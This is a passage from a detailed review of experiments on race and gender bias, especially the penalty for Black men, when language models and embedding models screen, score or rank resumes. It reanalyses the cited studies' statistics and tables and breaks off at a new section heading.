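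In a test of how associations relate to decisions, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It recommended the White candidate for the executive job more often. Across many such decisions, the odds of a choice against the marginalized group were 2.7 times as high for each one-point increase in the association score.

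That figure probably overstates the link between the association test and the decisions. GPT-4 completed both in the same prompt, one after the other, so one answer could influence the other. The decisions also used the same themes as the word lists. GPT-4 showed less bias when it judged one person at a time with a yes or no, which matters for systems that score each resume separately.

This experiment included no base models, so it shows that post-trained models have these associations, but not that the associations survived from pretraining. It also did not measure interactions between race and gender. The larger models tended to have stronger associations. Similarly, *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) reports that more advanced models showed more implicit bias in simulations, even though their explicit bias had fallen.

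In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied three small models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They recorded the models' internal activations for statements by experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and by beginners, and used the average difference as a direction for expertise. Shifting a model's activations in this direction made its answers more complex, which suggests that the direction affects behavior.

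They then added a line about the user, such as "I'm a woman", to professional questions. The expertise score varied with race and gender, while the reading level of the answers hardly changed. In the larger Gemma model, Black women and Hispanic women had the highest scores and White men had much lower ones, the reverse of the usual stereotype. The order of the groups was similar in the base and post-trained versions. This is some of the only evidence on how post-training affects groups defined by both race and gender, and it suggests that the internal differences mostly survive.

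The evidence from hiring is much weaker. Fuentes and Mueller gave the models 111 resumes for a computing job under the names of Black and White men and women. The table shows the percentage of resumes for which each model would hire the candidate, and the interaction between race and gender in percentage points.

| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
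| Gemma 2 2B | 47.7 | 48.6 | 50.5 | 46.8 | −4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.2 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 78.4 | +3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.6 | 95.5 | +0.9 |

These interactions amount to five, four and one resumes, and none of the differences between groups is statistically significant. With so few resumes, the experiment could detect only a very large gap. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the models' internal signals differ between groups in hiring even when the hiring rates do not, but their appendix shows no significant group differences in the expertise scores for this task. The internal differences they found were on the professional questions, and nobody has shown that these differences affect how a model judges a resume.

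### Bias that no corpus contains

Models can also form stereotypes about groups that don't exist. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. In each of 40 rounds, the model filled a job by choosing among four candidates from invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and was then told whether the hire had succeeded. Every candidate had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model was not told this.

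The jobs fell into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Wu and colleagues measured how unevenly a group's hires were spread over the classes, where *p* is the share of its hires in each class:

stratification = 2 − average over groups of (−Σ *p* log₂ *p*)

If every Tufa becomes a doctor, that group contributes 2, the maximum. If half become doctors and half lawyers, it contributes 1. Random assignment gives about 0.25 overall, because 40 rounds are too few for a perfectly even spread. Human players averaged 0.84, the leading models of the time averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83.

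The groups usually ended up in different jobs from one run to the next, so the models were mostly learning from early successes and failures in the game. But when Claude Sonnet 4 answered without first writing out its reasoning, its assignments were much more alike across runs, so the invented names or the order of the candidates may have influenced it.

Newer and larger models separated the groups more than older and smaller ones did. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, quotes the researchers' explanation that better models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes. If a Tufa doctor succeeds, a capable model has reason to hire another, and with a 90% success rate it seldom has reason to try anyone else. When Wu and colleagues lowered the rate to 10%, most models spread the groups more evenly. Telling the models to value diversity as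 well as successful hires reduced the separation most reliably.

A screener that scores each resume separately gets no feedback on how its earlier choices turned out, so learning from past hires cannot explain the gaps in a correspondence study. Such learning could affect a hiring agent that keeps a record of which employees did well. If a few accountants with the same gender and ethnicity happened to do well, the agent might start scoring similar candidates higher for accounting jobs, even if its training text had contained no stereotypes about accountants.

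## Experiments in which a model ranks resumes by similarity

The studies of web text measured how close people's names are to words such as "skilled". In retrieval-based screening, the same kind of closeness between a resume and a job description determines which candidates reach the recruiter. An association between a name and a job can therefore change a ranking directly.

Employers still rank resumes by similarity. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe comparing embeddings by cosine similarity as the core of modern matching systems in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026). The best-known evidence on gender and race together comes from Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 experiment.

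### How the experiment worked

Wilson and Caliskan took 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions from public datasets and sorted them into nine occupations, including accountants, engineers and secondary school teachers. They put a name at the top of each resume and changed nothing else. They used 20 first names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and another 40 White names for a separate test of name frequency, for a total of 120.

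The three embedding models were E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. All are based on Mistral-7B, and SFR-Embedding-Mistral is a further-trained version of E5-Mistral, so their results are not independent.

For accountants, 133 resumes with 80 names each make 10,640 versions. A model compares all of them with one job description, and the closest tenth, 1,064 versions, count as selected. If names made no difference, about 532 of these would have White names. A chi-square test measures how far the actual numbers depart from an even split:

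χ² = (White − 532)²/532 + (Black − 532)²/532

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level. For a single job description, that requires 564 White names, or 53% of those selected. But each test covers a whole occupation, and if it adds up the selections for all 99 accounting job descriptions, a White share of 50.3% is enough.

The test also assumes that selections are independent, although 80 versions of one strong resume tend to be selected together. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) describes the same problem in an audit of embedding models for recruitment. Treating every pair of biographies as independent gave a p-value near zero for a trivial difference of 0.0046 in similarity.

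### Results for the four groups

Three models and nine occupations give 27 tests for each comparison. The table shows the percentage of tests in which each group had a significant lead.

| Comparison | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9 | 11.1 | 37.0 |
| White men and White women | 18.5 | 25.9 | 55.6 |
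| Black men and Black women | 14.8 | 66.7 | 18.5 |
| White women and Black women | 48.1 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| White men and Black men | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The race percentages in the first row are not whole numbers of tests out of 27, so they may combine results at several cutoffs.

Most of the consistent racial disadvantage fell on Black men, although that row suggests a strong preference for White candidates of either gender. White names won all 27 tests among men, but won only 13 and lost 7 among women.

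The gender result is more misleading. Men's names won 14 tests and women's names 3, but White women won slightly more tests than White men (7 to 5), and Black women won far more than Black men (18 to 4). An employer who audited the models only for gender would conclude that they favor men. If the employer then raised all women's scores, the gap between Black women and Black men would widen.

Men lead overall but not among Black or White candidates separately, which is odd. Wilson and Caliskan attribute the gender differences largely to the preference for Black women over Black men, but that preference would give women the overall lead. One possible explanation is that the gender test applies a single cutoff to all 80 names. If most of the selected names are White, the gap between Black men and Black women affects few selections, and small leads for White men could become significant in the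 larger pool.

The four comparisons resemble the invented pattern with one low cell, in which Black men score lower than the other groups. They do not measure the interaction, because measuring it requires an average score or selection rate for each cell. Wilson and Caliskan also compared only groups that share a race or a gender, so they did not test Black women against White men, the comparison most relevant to the theory of double disadvantage.

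The models also differed. GritLM preferred White women to Black women in every occupation, and it preferred Black men to Black women more often than the other two models did. Its results therefore show a distinct penalty for Black men less clearly.

### How large the gaps were

In their 2025 policy summary, Wilson and Caliskan write that resumes with Black men's names "were selected only 14.8% of the time" compared with Black women's, and 0% compared with White men's. These figures are the percentage of tests in which Black men's resumes were favored, not the percentage of resumes selected. Black men's resumes could make up nearly half of the selections in each of the 27 tests and still have a figure of 0%.

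In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data to measure the gap. They took GritLM's 50 highest-ranked resumes from White and Black men in each screening and calculated the impact ratio, which averaged 0.763. It fell below 0.8 in 55% of screenings and below 0.666 in 21%.

Chance alone would produce many low ratios with only 50 places. If a coin flip assigned each place to a White or a Black man, the ratio would average about 0.81. It would fall below 0.8 in 48% of screenings and below 0.666 in 12%. The comparison is rough, because versions of the same resume tend to rank together, but it suggests that the typical gap in a single screening was modest. The ratio does not show which group was selected less often. Wilson and colleagues rate the knowledge behind their risk estimate as weak, because the simulation simplifies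 real screening and has no human reviewer.

The design also gives names unusual influence. The model ranks each resume against dozens of copies that differ only in name, so a tiny shift in similarity score can decide which copies pass. Real applicants also differ in experience and education, so a shift of the same size would matter only in close cases.

### The match with three hypotheses

Wilson and Caliskan argue that their results support all three of Ghavami and Peplau's hypotheses about intersectional stereotypes. They translate each hypothesis about traits into one about selection:

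- Bias against combined groups is not the sum of race bias and gender bias.
- The overall race result looks more like the comparison between men than the one between women.
- The overall gender result looks more like the comparison between White men and women than the one between Black men and women.

The race result fits best, because White names won 85.1% of tests overall, which is closer to the 100% among men than to the 48.1% among women. The claim about sums is plausible because Black men's results differ so much from the rest, but Wilson and Caliskan did not estimate an interaction.

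The gender result fits poorly with the idea that the model treats White women as typical women. The overall gender gap is closer to the gap among White names because White men and women often tied, but men led overall even though women led within both races. Any resemblance could also come from the mix of names selected. If most selected resumes have White names, the overall gap will mainly reflect the gap among those names, even if the model does not treat White women as typical.

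More fundamentally, the original hypotheses concern traits, and a ranking contains none.

The results by occupation also fit poorly with ordinary job stereotypes. Women's names had a significant lead only in GritLM, and only for engineers, sales workers, and marketing and sales managers, even though about 15% of US engineers are women. They had no significant lead in human resources, where women hold 76.5% of the jobs. Wilson and Caliskan infer that the models generally favor White and male names, regardless of the job.

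### Name frequency

The White names in the main experiment were much more common in the Dolma corpus than the Black men's names. Using equally common names reversed the racial preference. With the 40 extra White names, Black names won 51.9% of the tests and White names won 22.2%, while the rest showed no significant difference.

This is the most serious objection to reading the original 85.1% as a preference for White candidates, because it shows that the result depends on which White names the experiment uses. It does not prove that frequency is the reason, since the replacement names also differ in other ways. Many rare White names, such as Ethel, Mildred, Wilbert and Timmy, are old-fashioned or informal, and a model may associate them with age or class.

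The frequency counts are also crude because they include every use of a word. Most of the 281 million occurrences of "May" are the month or the verb, and the counts for "Grant", "Hope" and "Kenya" have similar problems. Dolma is a substitute for Mistral-7B's training text, which is not public.

Name frequency alone does not easily explain why Black men did worst. The median name appears in Dolma about 10 million times for both White groups, 1.8 million times for Black men and 0.5 million times for Black women. If rarity lowered scores, Black women should have lost to Black men, but they won 18 tests to 4. The racial gap should also have been larger among women, but it was smaller.

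The 20 names used for Black men include Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, which a model may associate with Muslims or Arabs as much as with Black Americans, and this probably also affects the results. Wilson and Caliskan ran the matched test only for race and gender separately, so it is unclear whether White men would still be favored over Black men in every test if their names were equally common.

Name frequency is a confound when a researcher wants to know whether a model responds to race. A White man with a rare name could be at the same disadvantage, while a Black man named Jackson might escape it. Frequency is still part of how the system treats an employer's applicants, though. If Black candidates tend to have names that are rarer in text, and the model ranks resumes with rare names lower, fewer of them will reach the recruiter.

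Web text can also produce bias without a stereotype, because some names appear in it far more often than others. "Demetrius" occurs about 510,000 times in Dolma and "Daniel" about 49 million, so a model has far less text from which to learn how "Demetrius" relates to accounting or anything else. *You are grounded!* (2020) notes that media coverage makes some people more visible in web corpora than others. Removing derogatory associations from web text would not fix a bias caused by name frequency.

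A newer experiment suggests that a name's popularity and its association with race can both affect a model's choices. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six language models choose between pairs of first names to fill a blank in a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, the models chose popular names and White names more often, and popularity had a larger effect than race. The task involved no resumes, so it is only indirect evidence about resume screening.

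### Shorter resumes

Wilson and Caliskan also reduced each resume to a name and a job title, so the name made up much more of the text. The gaps in selection rates grew, and the share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63% to 85.2%.

Shortening the resumes also shifted preferences toward women's and Black names. The share of gender tests favoring women's names rose from 11.1% to 33.3%, while the share favoring men's names stayed at 51.9%. In the race tests, the share favoring Black names rose from 8.6% to 33.3%, and the share favoring White names fell from 85.1% to 62.9%. Shorter resumes therefore did not simply magnify the existing preferences, and the effect of a name seems to depend on the text around it.

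Real applicants send more than a name and a title, but people new to the workforce have short resumes. If names matter gradually more as resumes get shorter, they would matter most for entry-level candidates. Wilson and Caliskan did not test intermediate lengths, and they cut long resumes off at 1,300 tokens.

### Other embedding models

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of test to four commercial embedding models, two from OpenAI, one from Cohere and one from Mistral. It used 100 names for each of the four groups, again with the surname Williams, and its resumes and job postings covered a wider range of occupations.

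All four models selected the groups unequally in some cases, but the favored group varied between models. With Cohere's model, White women were the largest group in the top tenth of resumes 48% of the time, and Black men were the largest 4% of the time. With Mistral's model, White men were the largest group 73% of the time and White women 5% of the time. The Cohere result resembles the earlier penalty for Black men. The difference between the models is evidence against the idea that all models learn the same ranking of groups from the web.

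Seshadri and colleagues also show how much the test depends on sample size. The four groups' shares differed significantly for an average of 3.7% of individual job postings. When they pooled the postings by occupation, as the 2024 experiment did, the figure rose to 30.7%. They attribute the rise mainly to the test's greater sensitivity with larger samples, rather than to larger gaps between the groups.

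A further test measured how often a resume drops out of the top group when only its name changes. When the group had five places, nearly half of the resumes in it dropped out. But swapping one White woman's name for a similarly common one had almost as much effect as switching to a name that signaled a different race or gender. With Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 73% of the top five resumes.

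Much of the movement is therefore instability, which can hurt any candidate. For example, a resume might drop out when the name Demetrius is changed to Darnell. Some of the movement, however, consistently favored one group, which is bias. In three of the four models, more resumes dropped out when a Black name replaced a White one than the reverse. In the same three models, more dropped out when a man's name replaced a woman's than the reverse. Both patterns are unfavorable to Black men, but they are separate results for race and gender and do not establish an interaction between the two.

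Tests of more recent models mostly cover gender alone. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports gender stereotypes in the embeddings that Gemma and Qwen3 models produce for job postings. For *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues changed the gendered wording of freelancers' profiles and ranked them with eleven embedding models. In English, where only a few pronouns changed, the top ten stayed the same in every model. In French, Spanish and German, where job titles and adjectives also change with gender, profiles often moved by more than 100 places, and some models consistently ranked the masculine version higher. The study did not vary names or ethnicity.

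Other details in a resume can also reveal a candidate's identity. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, removed names, pronouns and titles from synthetic candidates' biographies. They could still predict gender correctly 75% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, using embeddings from nine models together with other resume data. An experiment that changes only the name on a resume holds the other cues constant, so it can miss bias that depends on them.

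## Experiments in which a model gives a score or a callback

Black men fared worst when embedding models ranked resumes by similarity to a job description. Chat models are trained differently and judge resumes differently, but one large experiment with them also found that Black men fared worst. Several other experiments either found no such penalty or reported race and gender in a way that would hide one.

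### A penalty that the racial average hides

An and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score roughly 361,000 fictitious resumes from 0 to 100. The resumes were for 20 entry-level positions taken from real job postings. Some of these positions had few women or Black workers, and others had many. Each of the four combinations of gender and race had a quarter of the resumes, and the applicants lived in California, Florida, Georgia, New York or Texas.

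The table gives each group's difference from White men, adjusted for the job, the state and the contents of the resume. The last column is for a hypothetical employer that advances everyone who scores at least 80.

| Group | Score | Chance of advancing, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 |
| White men | 0 | 0 |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 |

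The interaction in the scores is

(0.379 − (−0.303)) − (0.223 − 0) = 0.682 − 0.223 = 0.459

Women scored higher than men in both groups, but the gap was three times as large among Black candidates. Black women scored 0.156 points above White women, while Black men scored 0.303 points below White men. Averaging the two gives −0.074, the overall racial gap An and colleagues report. An employer who audited GPT-3.5 for race alone would see a gap a quarter the size of the one Black men face.

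Pooling everyone except White men hides the penalty completely. Black women, White women and Black men together scored 0.099 points higher than White men, so a test that grouped them as "minority" candidates would show the model favoring them.

An interaction this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The racial gap of −0.074 is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level, which implies a standard error of about 0.04. The interaction's standard error should be about twice that, so the estimate is more than five standard errors from zero. These standard errors allow for variation between jobs, but not for the choice of names. An and colleagues also found the same pattern in 500 random subsamples, each with a fifth of the resumes. A few odd resumes are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but a few odd names could have, because every subsample draws on the same names.

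The gaps were small in practice. About 35% of the resumes reached the cutoff of 80. Assuming equal numbers in each group, the differences in the table imply that 36.3% of Black women, 36.0% of White women, 34.6% of White men and 33.2% of Black men would advance. That means 14 fewer Black men than White men would advance for every thousand applicants from each group. The lowest rate is 0.91 times the highest, well above the 0.8 threshold.

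In their summary for VoxDev, An and colleagues estimate that gaps of this size could affect about 190,000 Black women, 820,000 White women and 150,000 Black men in the United States, even if employers used the tools only for entry-level positions. Dividing these numbers by the gaps gives about 11 million Black women, 59 million White women and 11 million Black men, roughly the entire labor force of each group. The estimates therefore seem to assume that every worker in these groups applies through such a system, which is far more people than apply for entry-level positions.

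Women had an advantage both in jobs with an above-median share of women and in those with a below-median share, and Black men had a penalty both in jobs with many Black workers and in those with few. But this test only split 20 jobs into two halves, so it could miss a reversal in a handful of them. By contrast, among the European employers that Di Stasio and Larsen studied, ethnic penalties for men and women depended on how many women worked in the occupation.

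Giving the model a full job posting instead of only a job title made little difference, whether or not the posting included an equal opportunity statement. The applicant's state seemed to matter more. The advantage for women was larger, and the penalty for Black men smaller, on resumes from California and New York than on resumes from Florida, Georgia and Texas. An and colleagues suggest that the model may pick up on the state's political leaning, even though the prompt did not mention politics. They call the evidence only suggestive because it comes from five states, which differ in many other ways.

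The preprint covers only GPT-3.5. In the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and found differences of about 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired. Their abstract attributes the bias against Black men to "many models". The VoxDev summary attributes it to most of the models in one passage and to all five in another, and gives figures only for GPT-3.5. The interaction of 0.459 therefore describes only GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, and it is less clear how far it extends to the other four.

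### Fourteen models with separate gaps for race and gender

Gao and colleagues tested 14 newer models and used a different kind of answer, a yes or no for each candidate. They made four pairs of candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 postings for entry-level jobs at large US companies. In each pair, one candidate had a Black name and the other had a White name. Each model gave an answer for both candidates in all 24,024 pairs.

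GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favored White names. It advanced only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is the difference divided by the number of pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

That is almost exactly the racial gap among the employers that Kline and colleagues tested. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap.

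To measure gender gaps, Gao and colleagues made male and female versions of the profiles for both races. Of the 13 models they report results for, only GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men. The table shows some of the results in percentage points, where a positive number means the model favored White or male candidates.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
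| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Models that favored Black names also tended to favor women's names. Gao and colleagues think a common cause in post-training may have shifted both preferences.

These gaps cannot show whether a model still penalizes Black men. GPT-4o mini, for example, favored Black names by 0.61 points. It could have favored Black women and Black men by about that much each. It could also have favored Black women over White women by 2.2 points and White men over Black men by 1.0, which also averages to about 0.6 points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-5.4 mini could likewise treat all four groups alike, or have opposite gaps that cancel out, as in the crossed pattern described earlier.

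The experiment has the data to tell these possibilities apart, because each model judged candidates from all four groups. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the man and the woman different answers in 2,577 of the 48,048 gender pairs. If these pairs are split about evenly between the races, the gender gap within each race has a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points, and the difference between the two gaps (the interaction) has a standard error of about 0.21 points. An and colleagues' figures for the cutoff of 80 imply an interaction of 1.7 points, so an effect of that size would be easy to detect.

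### One model, opposite results

Both experiments included GPT-3.5, but their results differ on whom it favors. A third experiment's results on race differ from both. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of recorded interviews. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, by changing names, pronouns and other cues. The models rated each candidate from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

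| Experiment with GPT-3.5 | Type of answer | Gender favored | Race favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Women | White, by very little |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no | Men | White |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | Women | Black |

Part of the disagreement could come from updates, because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5 under the same name. Gao and colleagues used a version they date to May 2023, while Gaebler and colleagues' published analysis uses one labeled January 2024. Updates are unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, though. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two resume-screening studies that used the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias, while the other found neither but found discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation.

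This weakens Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the bias reversed direction between model generations. Their older generation is GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and that model favored women in the other two experiments. Gaebler and colleagues also tested several other models from 2023, including Claude 2 and Mistral 7B. The models they tested generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White candidates, although the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. A preference for White men was therefore not typical of models from 2023, at least for teaching jobs.

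Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 still favored women and minority candidates when they reworded the prompt, removed the interviews, added federal guidance on discrimination, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”*, which covers eleven models, also estimates a separate effect for each name. These effects were small and barely changed the gaps between groups. This suggests that the results did not depend much on which names they chose, though An and colleagues used a different set.

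Their analysis has the same limitation as Gao and colleagues'. The regression includes one term for gender and one for race, which amounts to assuming the gender gap is the same in every racial group. If a model rated Black women much higher and Black men slightly lower than White candidates of the same gender, this regression would show a moderate advantage for Black candidates.

### Whether the models can judge resumes at all

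A model that gives every candidate the same score has no gender gap, no racial gap and no interaction between gender and race, but it is useless for hiring. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) therefore tested both how models treat different groups and whether they can tell a suitable candidate from an unsuitable one. The experiments used the free versions of eight products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. Some offered both a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode, which made 13 versions in total.

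Webster wrote three resumes, one each for a finance director, a human resources manager and a senior vice president for fraud. Three experienced recruiters rated the candidates' fit for these jobs at 76, 55 and 33 out of 100 on average. In the competence test, each model scored every resume, without a name, against the job it was written for and against the other two.

For the human resources job, ChatGPT's fast version gave the human resources candidate 83, the fraud candidate 61 and the finance candidate 24. Grok's fast version gave the same three candidates 92, 92 and 89. Across all jobs, whether a resume matched the job explained 79% of the variation in ChatGPT's scores and none of the variation in Grok's.

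Grok's fast version had looked like the fairest of the 13 models because, for the finance and human resources jobs, each group's average score exactly matched the score for the nameless resume. Webster calls this an "illusion of neutrality", because a model that fails to evaluate candidates can appear unbiased.

Another test used a service worker's resume that was full of misplaced financial terms. For example, it mentioned overhearing conversations about working capital. These terms strongly affected some models' ratings for the finance director job. A model that responds to vocabulary in this way might also respond to a name without making a coherent assessment of the candidate.

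The same caution applies to GPT-5.4 mini's near-zero gaps in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The two profiles in each pair had identical qualifications, so we cannot tell from the gaps whether the model's answers depend on qualifications at all. Equal callback rates are better evidence of fairness when a separate test shows that the model calls back strong candidates more often than weak ones.

### Webster's results for combined groups

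Webster also put 18 names typical of Black, Hispanic and White men and women on the three resumes, and compared the scores with those of the nameless version. Gemini's fast version, for example, scored the fraud resume 8 to 24 points lower with a name from any of the six groups. A comparison between groups, with White men as the baseline, would have missed most of that drop.

The largest standardized effect was a penalty for White men in the fast version of Mistral's LeChat, on the human resources resume. The effect size was 6.9, but the score dropped by only 6.3 points. The effect size was so large because the model gave nearly the same score every time.

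Webster's clearest examples of an interaction between race and gender are the two versions of Gemini on the human resources resume. The table shows average scores relative to the nameless resume. It also shows the interaction between gender and the Black–White difference, which is calculated from those scores.

| Version | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
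| Gemini, fast | −14.9 | −5.4 | −5.3 | −6.0 | −10.2 |
| Gemini, slow | −1.6 | +1.8 | −6.4 | +2.0 | +5.0 |

White men are the exception in the fast version and Black men are the exception in the slow one, so the two interactions have opposite signs. Both results were significant at the 5% level in a test that also included Hispanic candidates. But 13 versions and three resumes allow 39 such tests, about two of which would be significant by chance alone.

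Applying the formula to all 39 sets of averages gives 20 positive interactions, 17 negative ones and two of exactly zero. White men had the lowest score of the four groups in 17 cases and Black men in 13. Women rarely had the lowest score, which agrees with the advantage for women that An and colleagues found. There is no sign of a consistent penalty for Black men in particular.

This does not contradict An and colleagues, because Webster's experiment was too small to detect an effect the size of theirs. Each group had only three names, and each name received three scores per resume. If scores have a standard deviation of 5, the interaction has a standard error of about 3.3 points, seven times An and colleagues' estimate. The experiment is better evidence that any large interactions do not follow the same pattern in every product.

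### Comparing the interaction results

The experiments by An and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues provide the two most precise estimates. An and colleagues found a strong interaction between race and gender, while Wang and colleagues, who labeled candidates' race and gender explicitly, found no interaction distinguishable from zero.

| Experiment | Signal of identity | Task | Interaction between race and gender |
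|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Names | Score from 0 to 100 | +0.459 points |
| Wang and colleagues, 20 models | Labels | Choice between two candidates | −0.017 in log-odds, not significant |
| Gao and colleagues, 14 models | Names | Yes or no | Not reported |
| Gaebler and colleagues, 11 models | Names, pronouns and titles | Rating from 1 to 5 | Race and gender estimated separately |
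| Webster, 13 versions | Names | Score from 1 to 100 | Positive and negative |

The two main estimates use different scales, but this does not explain why they disagree. The pass rates at a cutoff of 80 can be converted into log-odds, the scale that Wang and colleagues used, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows each group's difference from White men in log-odds.

| Group | An and colleagues, cutoff of 80 | Wang and colleagues |
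|---|---|---|
| White women | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| Black men | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| Black women | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| Interaction | +0.08 | −0.02 |

The 95% interval for the interaction in Wang and colleagues' experiment has an upper limit of about +0.01, well below 0.08. The comparison is rough because passing a cutoff is different from beating one other candidate. But the average advantage for women is similar in the two experiments, at about 0.10 and 0.12, so the conversion does not seem to distort the results badly. The results differ mainly on race, especially for Black men, who had a penalty in one experiment and an advantage in the other.

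The racial gap in An and colleagues' scores also runs in opposite directions for women and men, so no change of scale can remove this interaction.

### Names and labels

An interaction measured with names could come from differences in how common the names are or in the social class they suggest. Labels avoid that problem, but post-training may affect how a model responds to them.

Demographic labels can have strong effects. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* had six models act as recruiters and varied the language of the job posting. Language that hinted at excluding some groups led to much lower scores for non-White candidates, and assertive, achievement-oriented language lowered women's scores. When the experimenters tested the explicit demographic label separately, they found that it was the main cause of the differences. So a label does not always lead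 to favorable treatment, and its effect can depend on the rest of the prompt.

Wang and colleagues found an overall preference for Black candidates with labels, and Gao and colleagues found it with names, so the choice between labels and names does not explain why most newer models show this preference. That choice could still explain the interaction, which neither experiment measured with names. The most direct test would give the same models the same resumes with names in one version and labels in the other, but none of the experiments compared here did this.

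### Models and tasks

Differences between models are a plausible explanation. None of An and colleagues' five models is among Wang and colleagues' 20, most of which are newer. Even two models from the same developer can differ. Gao and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B favored Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear racial gap. An average over 20 models could also hide interactions in opposite directions, like those in the two versions of Gemini.

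Results also depend on the task. The clearest evidence comes from *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025), which altered real resumes from ten fields to suggest different racial groups or genders. Five models scored each resume separately and also ranked resumes in small batches. GPT-4o mini gave all five racial groups nearly the same average score, between 4.38 and 4.43. When it ranked five resumes at a time, one from each group, Black candidates had an average rank of 1.7 and Native American candidates 4.3, where 1 is best.

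Ranking forces a model to order candidates it would score equally, so a slight preference can have a large effect. The resumes in a batch also came from different people, so some of the gap in ranks could reflect differences in quality. In pairs of one man and one woman, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the man first about 89% of the time, although An and colleagues report that the same model gives women higher scores.

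These results deserve some caution. The average ranks for men and women should add up to 3, but those for GPT-4o add up to 2.65, so at least one is wrong. Some figures in the text also do not match the tables. Wen and colleagues report race and gender separately, so their results cannot help settle the question about Black men.

A resume's position can also influence the model's choice more than the candidate's gender does. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o mini chose the woman in 54.8% of mixed-gender pairs, but chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues randomized the order and included it in their analysis, so position is unlikely to have produced their result. In an experiment that does not balance the order, a position effect could easily look like a gender preference.

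The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* likewise reports a disparity when models chose between candidates that was not apparent when they evaluated resumes individually. Employers might also give models tasks other than evaluation. Armstrong and colleagues had a language model both evaluate and write resumes, and *Exploring the occupational biases and stereotypes of Chinese large language models* summarizes their results as signs of bias by gender, race and education.

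However, the difference in task cannot by itself explain why An and colleagues and Wang and colleagues disagree. If choosing between two candidates magnifies small preferences, Wang and colleagues should have found a larger interaction, unless their models had none to magnify. The disagreement more likely comes from some combination of the models tested and how the studies signaled identity. A preregistered ranking test by Vohra and Ravikiran detected no gap, so ranking does not guarantee one either.

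Gao and colleagues could narrow down the possible explanations without a new experiment, because four of their models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B) also appear in Wang and colleagues' study. If these models' callback rates for the four groups showed a clear penalty for Black men, differences between models could not explain why Wang and colleagues found none, and the names or the yes-or-no task would be more likely explanations. If the rates showed no interaction, the penalty would seem more likely to be specific to GPT-3.5 and perhaps other models of its time.

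## Experiments on pay estimates, job suggestions and written assessments

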